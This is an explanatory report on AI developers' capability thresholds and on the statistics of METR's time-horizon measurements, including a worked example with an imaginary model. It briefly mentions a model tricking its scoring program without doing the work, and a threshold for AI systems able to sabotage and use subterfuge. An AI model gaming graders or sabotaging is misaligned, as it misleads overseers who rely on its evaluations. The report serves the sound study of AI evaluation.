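# AI safety thresholds and the uncertainty of measured capability levels

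## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a specified ability that, once a model has it, places new obligations on the developer under its own policy or a law. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the developer may have to protect the model better against theft, restrict what users can get out of it, or hold back its release. Developers and outside evaluators test for such abilities largely by giving the model a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, and counting how many it completes. They could reasonably have chosen a different suite, which might have led them to a different conclusion.

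### Frontier safety frameworks

Most capability thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for in its most advanced ("frontier") models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Developers most often worry that models will help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research.

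The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research center, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but add that it is not yet entirely clear what counts as a violation. A mistaken measurement can therefore have legal as well as safety consequences.

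### If-then commitments

A typical framework centers on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if they are not. Its main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract that advice, and must store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model.

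Part of the appeal of a conditional promise is political. People who expect dangerous abilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, because it requires little of them until the condition is met. A company can also plan for it by estimating when its models will meet the condition and hiring security staff in time. These benefits assume that people can tell when the condition has been met.

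### Capability, risk and compute

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets a limit on acceptable harm, usually as a probability combined with a severity. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Both limits are set without reference to the design of the aircraft or reactor.

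Some developers instead base thresholds on a harm, such as the spread of a known biological weapon to unskilled groups, and ask whether their model would uniquely enable it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from an industry body, calls these outcome-based thresholds. Compute thresholds depend only on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes extra risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The amount of compute is easy to establish, even before training ends, but it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

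Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but an imperfect one. The same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They suggest that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that limit.

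Few companies have taken that first step with any precision. Frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. When Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

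The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a sequence in which a developer first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If the tests wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold, the developer may never make the fuller assessment that could have exposed the error.

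### From test to decision

Heron is an imaginary model. Its developer has promised stricter security for the weights of any model that can independently do software and research work that would take a skilled engineer a 40-hour week.

The developer's evaluation team first has to choose tasks. Ideally it would test Heron on real research projects, but these are slow, messy and hard to grade, so it settles for 150 self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. The team pays engineers to do the tasks and times them. The tasks take a person between a few minutes and 100 hours.

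Compromises in testing are normal, and some fields require larger ones. The ideal way to learn whether a model can help a novice build a weapon would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they succeed, but that test is too dangerous to run. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a range of substitutes, from laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen to written questions about chemistry and biology. The written questions are the cheapest substitute and were the most common when the primer appeared. They are deliberately designed to demand less than the ability in the threshold, so a model that fails them is probably far from having that ability, but passing them doesn't show that a model has it.

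Next, the team connects Heron to software that lets it run code and use tools, and gives it six tries at each task, the number METR uses in its own tests. That makes 900 attempts. In some of them, Heron may trick the scoring program without doing the work, so reviewers read the suspicious attempts and correct their scores. Other errors are harder to spot. Heron will look weaker than it is if the team has set up the tools badly, and stronger than it is if its training data included some of the solutions.

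Heron succeeds in 540 attempts, or 60 percent. The percentage means little by itself, because the team could have raised it by adding easy tasks. Analysts therefore use the engineers' times to convert the results to a scale of human working hours, which puts Heron at 30 hours.

A committee then has to decide what to do with a measurement of 30 and a threshold of 40. It might conclude that Heron is below the line, order more tests, or apply the safeguards anyway because 30 is too close to 40. Real developers have faced the same choice. Looking back on two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models were clearly near a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*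 (2026) no longer tries to specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and relies on analysis and argument instead.

Suppose a second team, with the same instructions and budget, wrote 150 different tasks, and Heron's result on them was 45 hours. Neither team made a mistake and the model is the same, but whether it needs stricter security depends on which suite is used. Task-sampling error is the error that arises because a suite is one of many that people could have written.

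Careful evaluators report such a measurement with a range called a confidence interval. If they repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks and calculated a range each time, a stated share of those ranges, usually 95 percent, would contain the true value. Heron's interval might run from 15 to 60 hours, which leaves open whether the model has passed 40 hours.

The scale in the Heron example is real. METR introduced it in March 2025 as the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labor that the model can replace at that success rate. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. The success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar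 length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the same model can have a very different horizon in another field.

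### Levels, relative quantities and trends

Heron's 30 hours is a claim about level, meaning how capable one model is on an absolute scale. Test results can also support other kinds of claims, and an error in the test may not affect them all equally.

If a school unknowingly measures its pupils with a ruler that is missing its first two centimeters, every child will measure two centimeters too tall. Anna, who is 118 centimeters tall, will measure 120, and Ben, who is 124, will measure 126. If a fairground ride admits children from 120 centimeters, Anna will get on when she should not. But the measured difference of six centimeters between Anna and Ben is still correct. If Anna grows six centimeters in the following year, she will measure 126, so her measured growth will be correct too.

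Anna's height is a level. The gap between her and Ben is a relative quantity, which for AI means the difference or ratio between two models, or between a model and a reference group such as human experts, on the same tasks. Her growth per year is a trend. For AI, a trend is the rate at which levels rise from one model to the next, often expressed as a doubling time, the number of months in which the best models' time horizon doubles. A task suite that is easy throughout acts much like the broken ruler, since it inflates every model's measured level. Time horizons are usually compared as ratios, so the equivalent of the missing two centimeters is an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. If easy tasks double the measured horizons of both Heron and its predecessor, the ratio between them does not change.

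Suppose instead that the school uses a cloth tape that has stretched by a tenth, so that each marked centimeter covers 1.1 real ones. The six-centimeter difference between Anna and Ben now measures about 5.5, and so does Anna's growth. If only the upper part of the tape has stretched, children who grow at a steady rate will seem to slow down once they reach it. A task suite can have the same fault, for instance if its longest tasks are unusually hard for a model relative to the time they take a person.

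Two claims about AI policy follow from the distinction between capability levels and trends, and both are partly true. The first is that capability thresholds depend on levels. They apply once a model reaches a set level, though some also refer to other things. The second is that levels are much less certain than trends, because much of the error in a task suite shifts all models together, though some of it stretches the scale instead. If both claims were wholly true, developers and lawmakers would have tied their most important safeguards to the less certain of two available measures.

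## What the thresholds in force require

The thresholds differ in how far they depend on capability levels, as their wording shows. Some describe an ability, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system. Others compare a model with human specialists, or compare people who use the model with people who have no AI. A threshold can also refer to how fast AI is improving, or to an input such as the amount of computing used in training.

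Companies revise these documents often. The July version of Anthropic's policy was still the newest when the company updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to change the framework, but two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it applied the existing cybersecurity threshold to a new model. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

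### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help people with little training make a known type of weapon. Anthropic's covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. OpenAI has two levels in each field, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help toward creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

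By using 2021 as its baseline, OpenAI in effect compares a person who has the model with a person who has no AI, because a novice in 2021 had search engines and textbooks but no capable chatbot. If the baseline were the best tools of 2026, each new model could stay under the threshold by improving only slightly on the last one, and enough small improvements could take novices all the way to a weapon. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons, but whether help is significant depends on what people could do without it.

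The most direct test is a trial that randomly gives some novices the model and others only the internet, then gives both groups the same harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Neither company states how large the difference between the groups would have to be to meet its threshold. If 10 percent of novices succeeded without the model and 20 percent succeeded with it, one reader could call the help meaningful because the success rate doubled, while another could object that 80 percent of those with the model still failed.

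Both companies have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, there might be hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These figures describe a scenario, not scores that a model could get on a test.

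A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class US health authorities use for the worst pathogens. A model also qualifies if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. This second criterion describes the ability directly and uses no comparison group.

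Google DeepMind's threshold concerns models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on both what the model can do and how many people would try to cause harm, so testing the model is not enough to determine whether it meets the threshold.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds come closest to describing ability alone. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)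 repeats the Critical wording.

Evaluators can test this ability more directly than they can test help with weapons, because they can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment. But a successful attack proves only that the model can break that piece of software. The threshold is about "many" systems, so someone has to decide how many that is and which ones to test. A team that picked older industrial software could reach a different conclusion from one that picked web browsers, which is another example of task-sampling error.

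Google DeepMind words its cyber threshold like its biological one. A model reaches it if it can give enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, but it has one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage themselves. This threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act on their own and use subterfuge. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a better one.

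### AI research

Thresholds for AI research differ from the others because some already refer to speed. The companies worry that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone is prepared for it.

Anthropic's threshold can be crossed in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing, is responsible for much of the doubling.

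AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together have the same effect as training with nine times the computing. A year at double the rate brings two normal years of progress, a factor of 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18. In general, if progress normally multiplies something by *g* each year, progress at *r* times the rate multiplies it by *g<sup>r</sup>*. Measured by time horizons, a doubled rate halves the doubling time, so if horizons normally doubled every six months, they would have to double every three.

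To define "normal", Anthropic compares the current rate of progress both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Using only that earlier period keeps the second baseline from rising as AI speeds up the work. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut yearly progress from ninefold to threefold, and AI's contribution to research brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, to two threefold gains a year instead of one, yet progress would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, since the trend could just as well continue as accelerate. It clarified this only in July 2026, when it also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

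The February 2026 policy had a more basic ambiguity. It referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The difference is large, because researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily make models improve twice as fast. They may still be limited by the number of chips they have, for example.

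The words "or expect" allow the company to act on a forecast. Anthropic used them in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company considered its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and determined that it had met the threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Either a leading or a lagging indicator is enough for the Critical threshold. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a "superhuman" research scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the step between two of OpenAI's 2024 models, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI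 gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

Five times the rate is a much higher bar than double. In Anthropic's example, where progress is normally ninefold a year, it would mean progress of about 59,000-fold a year. A six-month doubling time would shrink to about five weeks. By the time OpenAI had observed such a rate for several months, models would have gone through several generations, which is presumably why the company also wanted a leading indicator. But that indicator is vague. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI has given no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from those systems.

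Google DeepMind has a similar pair of thresholds without the numbers. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the second if developers' use of it has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

### Legal thresholds

Laws mostly use size to decide which companies and models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations carry systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large. California's SB 53 covers models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue limit. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and from 2028 will also require large developers to have annual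 independent audits.

Revenue, like compute, is easy to check without a task suite. But when a law relies on size, a small, well-trained model can be exempt even if it is more capable than a large one the law covers.

Once a law covers a developer, the developer's own framework sets thresholds based on capability. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, expects companies to define tiers of risk largely by what their models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this for European and Californian law. It describes its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks as a way of quantifying capabilities, but they contain no scores. The upper two tiers in each field largely repeat the High and Critical wording of the Preparedness Framework.

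The two OpenAI documents define severe harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal document includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the wording of the capability threshold barely changes between the documents, which suggests that OpenAI did not calculate it from the limit on harm. Under that method, which Koessler and colleagues recommend, a lower limit on harm would lead to a lower capability threshold.

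The legal document also covers AI manipulation of people, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation because it considers its methods too immature and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

### What happens after a crossing

A model that reaches OpenAI's High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases it. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must also judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

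Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers, so another test result above that threshold would change little. It plans to do more for automated research, including keeping records of all critical development work, having AI search them for signs of danger, and pursuing unconventional security projects to defend against the world's best-equipped attackers. It recommends that the industry go further, with each developer making a strong case that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

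Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It has committed to delay development if necessary when it has crossed the AI-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon cross it. It would also delay if all competitors with such models had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. It can pause in other circumstances but has not promised to. So even where a threshold is defined without reference to competitors, Anthropic's obligation to delay depends partly on how it compares with them.

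### The thresholds compared

The table sorts the thresholds by their wording. If a company gives two ways to cross a threshold and they differ in type, each has its own row. The last column gives the evidence that would most directly show whether the threshold has been crossed, even if no one has collected it.

| Threshold | Type | Number in the wording | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
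| Anthropic: help with known weapons | Comparison with people without the model | None | Trial with and without the model |
| Anthropic: help with new weapons | Comparison with top specialists, in a world with 2023 AI | Size of team and harm, but no score | Expert teams working on harmless stand-ins |
| Anthropic: sabotage by AI systems | Absolute capability, plus access | None | Sabotage tests and records of access |
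| Anthropic: replacing research staff | Comparison with its own staff | Cost within a factor of 5 | Models doing real research jobs |
| Anthropic: faster AI progress | Speed | Double the rate | Trend in capabilities, and evidence of its cause |
| OpenAI: High, biology | Comparison with people using 2021 tools | None | Trial with and without the model |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology | Absolute capability | None | Laboratory work on harmless stand-ins |
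| OpenAI: High, cyber | Absolute capability | None | Attacks on protected test networks |
| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Absolute capability | None | Attacks on a range of real software |
| OpenAI: High, AI research | Comparison with its researchers in 2024 | One assistant per researcher | Studies of researchers' output |
| OpenAI: Critical, superhuman scientist | Comparison with human scientists | None | Scientists and models doing the same research |
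| OpenAI: Critical, faster AI progress | Speed | One-fifth of the time | Dates and sizes of model improvements |
| Google DeepMind: help with weapons | Comparison with people without the model | None | Trial, plus an estimate of harm |
| Google DeepMind: help with cyberattacks | Comparison with people without the model | None | Trial, plus an estimate of harm |
| Google DeepMind: automating research | Comparison with its research teams | None | Models doing real research jobs |
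| Google DeepMind: faster AI progress | Speed | None | Trend in capabilities, and evidence of its cause |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Input | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Training records |
| California: covered model | Input | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training records |
| California and New York: large developer | Size of company | $500 million a year | Company accounts |

Only four of the sixteen company thresholds are worded in absolute terms. Nine others compare the model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 or a human specialist. A more capable model gets closer to these thresholds regardless of what competitors do, so in practice they also depend on the model's absolute level of capability.

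Thresholds defined by a comparison can still be easier to measure. Suppose the fairground ride admitted every child taller than Ben. If the attendant measured both children with the same faulty ruler, the missing two centimeters would not matter. If he compared Anna's new measurement with a correct record of Ben's height, they would. A trial with and without the model is like measuring both children with the same ruler, because both groups do the same tasks. Tasks that are too easy or too hard for everyone would still hide the difference between the groups. OpenAI cannot repeat the measurement for its 2024 researchers because they have worked with AI ever since.

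The remaining three thresholds refer to speed, and all of them concern AI research. The claim that thresholds depend on capability levels is therefore fair for biology and cyberattacks but only partly true for AI research, because each of the three companies has a speed threshold there as well as one that depends on what its models can do.

No company threshold in the table compares one model with another, but some rules for when to assess a model further do. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. OpenAI tests a minor update if its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. In both cases the comparison triggers an assessment, and the company then decides on safeguards based on what the model can do.

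### From wording to test score

Hardly any of the thresholds contain a number that a test could produce, so someone has to decide what score would correspond to the words. OpenAI does this in advance with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. Its framework gives no values for them. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results. It can recommend treating the threshold as crossed or taking no further action, or it can order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

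Like written questions about biology, some of these automated tests are better at showing that a model falls below a threshold than at showing that it has reached one, as OpenAI acknowledges in its legal framework. Even a low score is not conclusive, because OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities users may later get out of a model.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, had more numbers than the current one. It included a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the danger level, and the company tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of testing was too immature for anyone to say how large it should be. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It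 reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early.

Heron's developer avoided this problem by setting the threshold at 40 hours. Suppose it had instead promised stricter security for a model as useful as "a very capable mid-career research engineer". One committee member might think such an engineer can work alone on a 20-hour task, and another might say 80. Heron's measured 30 hours would be above the first member's threshold and far below the second's. The confidence interval of 15 to 60 hours reflects the choice of tasks, not this disagreement about what the threshold means.

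## How a set of tasks becomes a capability level

METR publishes its time-horizon method and data, so outsiders can follow each step from a model's passes and failures to a figure in hours. The steps below are those of Time Horizon 1.1, the suite of 228 tasks METR used for its public measurements up to May 2026. That month, METR began to warn that results above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a later update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

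### Tasks and human times

The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. A task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. No task takes more than 30 hours.

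METR groups similar tasks into 79 families. A family might consist of crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly larger one, so the second result adds little information. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To find out how long a task is, METR pays professionals with relevant experience to do it against the clock, with the same instructions and tools as the model. There are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long rather than five. *On the estimation and validity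 of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, partly because many people failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise or giving up early to move on to tasks that paid better. But some tasks are hard, and on the longest ones people often failed more than half the time. If one person finishes in six hours and another gives up after ten, only the six hours count. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, therefore says that the recorded lengths of long tasks may be too short, which would make models look weaker than they are. Random error has the opposite effect. METR has pointed out that the tasks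 with the longest recorded times are likely to include some whose times came out too long by chance. A model that passes those tasks looks stronger than it is.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A horizon of 30 hours is best understood as 30 hours of work for a capable newcomer, which an insider might finish in a day.

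### Fitting the curve

The model then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass mark at the level of a human professional.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100 percent on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones:

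*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the task's length in human time, and *h* and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>

When a task is *h* long, the right-hand side is 1, so success and failure are equally likely. That makes *h* the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls around that point as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a task half as long as the horizon has odds of two to one, or a 67 percent chance of success.

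A success rate of 80 percent means odds of four to one. Setting (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup> equal to 4 and solving for *t* gives the 80 percent horizon:

*t* = *h*(1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 for each doubling of task length on the original suite, which corresponds to a β of about 0.87 with the natural logarithms used here. At that slope, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, so anyone who sets a threshold in hours has to say which success rate it refers to.

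Exam designers use almost the same formula, but they use the candidates' answers to work out how hard each question is. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so it can calculate one model's horizon without using other models' results. But this method assumes that every doubling of length makes tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is untrue of tasks between two and 30 minutes long.

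### A worked example

Suppose Heron's developer had only six tasks, all from different families, and Heron tried each six times.

| Length of task | Heron's passes | Observed success rate | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 of 6 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 6 | 100% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 6 of 6 | 100% | 87% |
| 15 hours | 0 of 6 | 0% | 66% |
| 30 hours | 6 of 6 | 100% | 50% |
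| 60 hours | 2 of 6 | 33% | 35% |

For any choice of *h* and β, the formula gives a probability for each pass and fail in the table. Multiplying all 36 probabilities gives the probability of the whole set of results, and a computer searches for the *h* and β that maximize it. Here, *h* is about 31 hours and β is about 0.94, so Heron's 80 percent horizon is 31 × (1/4)<sup>1/0.94</sup>, or about seven hours.

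The curve doesn't pass near every observation. Heron always completed the 30-hour task, yet the curve gives it a 50 percent chance at that length because the failures at 15 and 60 hours lower the curve. The same thing happens with real data. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of the one- to two-hour tasks but had a horizon of only 59 minutes, because it completed none of the two- to four-hour tasks.

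Replacing the 30-hour task with another 30-hour task that Heron always fails lowers its horizon from 31 hours to about 10. A single replacement matters much less in a suite of 228 tasks, but an evaluator can learn much about where the curve crosses 50 percent only from tasks near that length, and there may be few of those.

Very easy tasks usually add little information. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Opus 4.6's 98 percent success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes is unsurprising, because the model passed 94 percent of attempts at tasks between about 16 minutes and an hour long. But easy tasks can still distort the result. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The curve had been shallow to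 allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, it fell more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

### How the confidence interval is made

METR uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much the choice of tasks matters, imitating new suites by drawing repeatedly from the tasks it has. Ideally, it would write many new suites and test the model on each, but that isn't practical.

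METR's version has three levels:

1. It draws 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some families come up twice or more, and on average about a third don't come up at all.
2. Within each family drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, it draws from the model's runs.

It then fits the curve to this artificial suite and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated the process 10,000 times. The 95 percent confidence interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the horizons. If Heron's interval runs from 15 to 60 hours, one in 40 artificial suites gave a horizon below 15 hours.

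In the six-task example, one draw might contain the 30-hour task twice and omit the 15-hour task, which would make Heron look much stronger. Another might do the reverse. METR draws families first because tasks in the same family tend to be similarly hard for a given model. Drawing tasks individually would treat them as unrelated, and the interval would usually be too narrow.

The interval covers chance in which task families and tasks are in the suite and in how the model's attempts went. It treats the human times as exact, although METR estimates that 20 percent of single timed attempts differ from a task's true length by more than a factor of about three. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14 percent. The interval also assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape and that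 the evaluators have set up the model's tools well.

METR considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, and believes that its intervals already account for it. They do so only if the suite resembles a random sample of the work that people care about. The bootstrap resamples existing tasks, so it can't account for kinds of work that the suite leaves out. For instance, none of METR's tasks involve working with other people, so none of the 10,000 artificial suites do either, and two models that differed only in their ability to collaborate would get the same interval.

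### Why more attempts help little

The cheapest way to get more data is to have the model try each task again, because evaluators don't have to write new tasks or pay people to be timed doing them. But the extra attempts mostly give the same information as the first ones.

Nguyen and Fithian measured how often a model's runs on the same task all had the same result. They calculated that about 60 percent of these sets of runs would be unanimous if each run were an independent draw, with a probability of success that depended only on the model and the length of the task. The figure is that high because models nearly always pass very easy tasks and fail very hard ones. In the actual data, 83 percent of sets were unanimous. A model that passes a task once will probably pass it again, even when the outcome seems uncertain from the task's length.

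To see what this means for precision, suppose that Heron, like GPT-5, always passes a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails another third, and that it has an even chance on every attempt at the rest. If evaluators give it *k* tasks near its horizon and *n* attempts at each, the variance of its average success rate, which is the square of the typical error, is

(1/6 + 1/(12*n*))/*k*

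The 1/6 comes from differences between tasks, and the 1/12 comes from chance in individual attempts. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, which is already small when *n* is six. Going from six attempts per task to an unlimited number would reduce the typical error by only 4 percent, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29 percent.

### The need for a task distribution

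Adding tasks brings an estimate closer to the truth only if there is a true value to approach. Nguyen and Fithian define that value precisely. They start with a task distribution *D*, a population of tasks together with the probability of drawing each one. A model's success curve *p*(*t*) is its average success rate on tasks of length *t* drawn from *D*. Its horizon at success rate *q* is the length at which the curve equals *q*:

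horizon at *q* = *p*<sup>−1</sup>(*q*)

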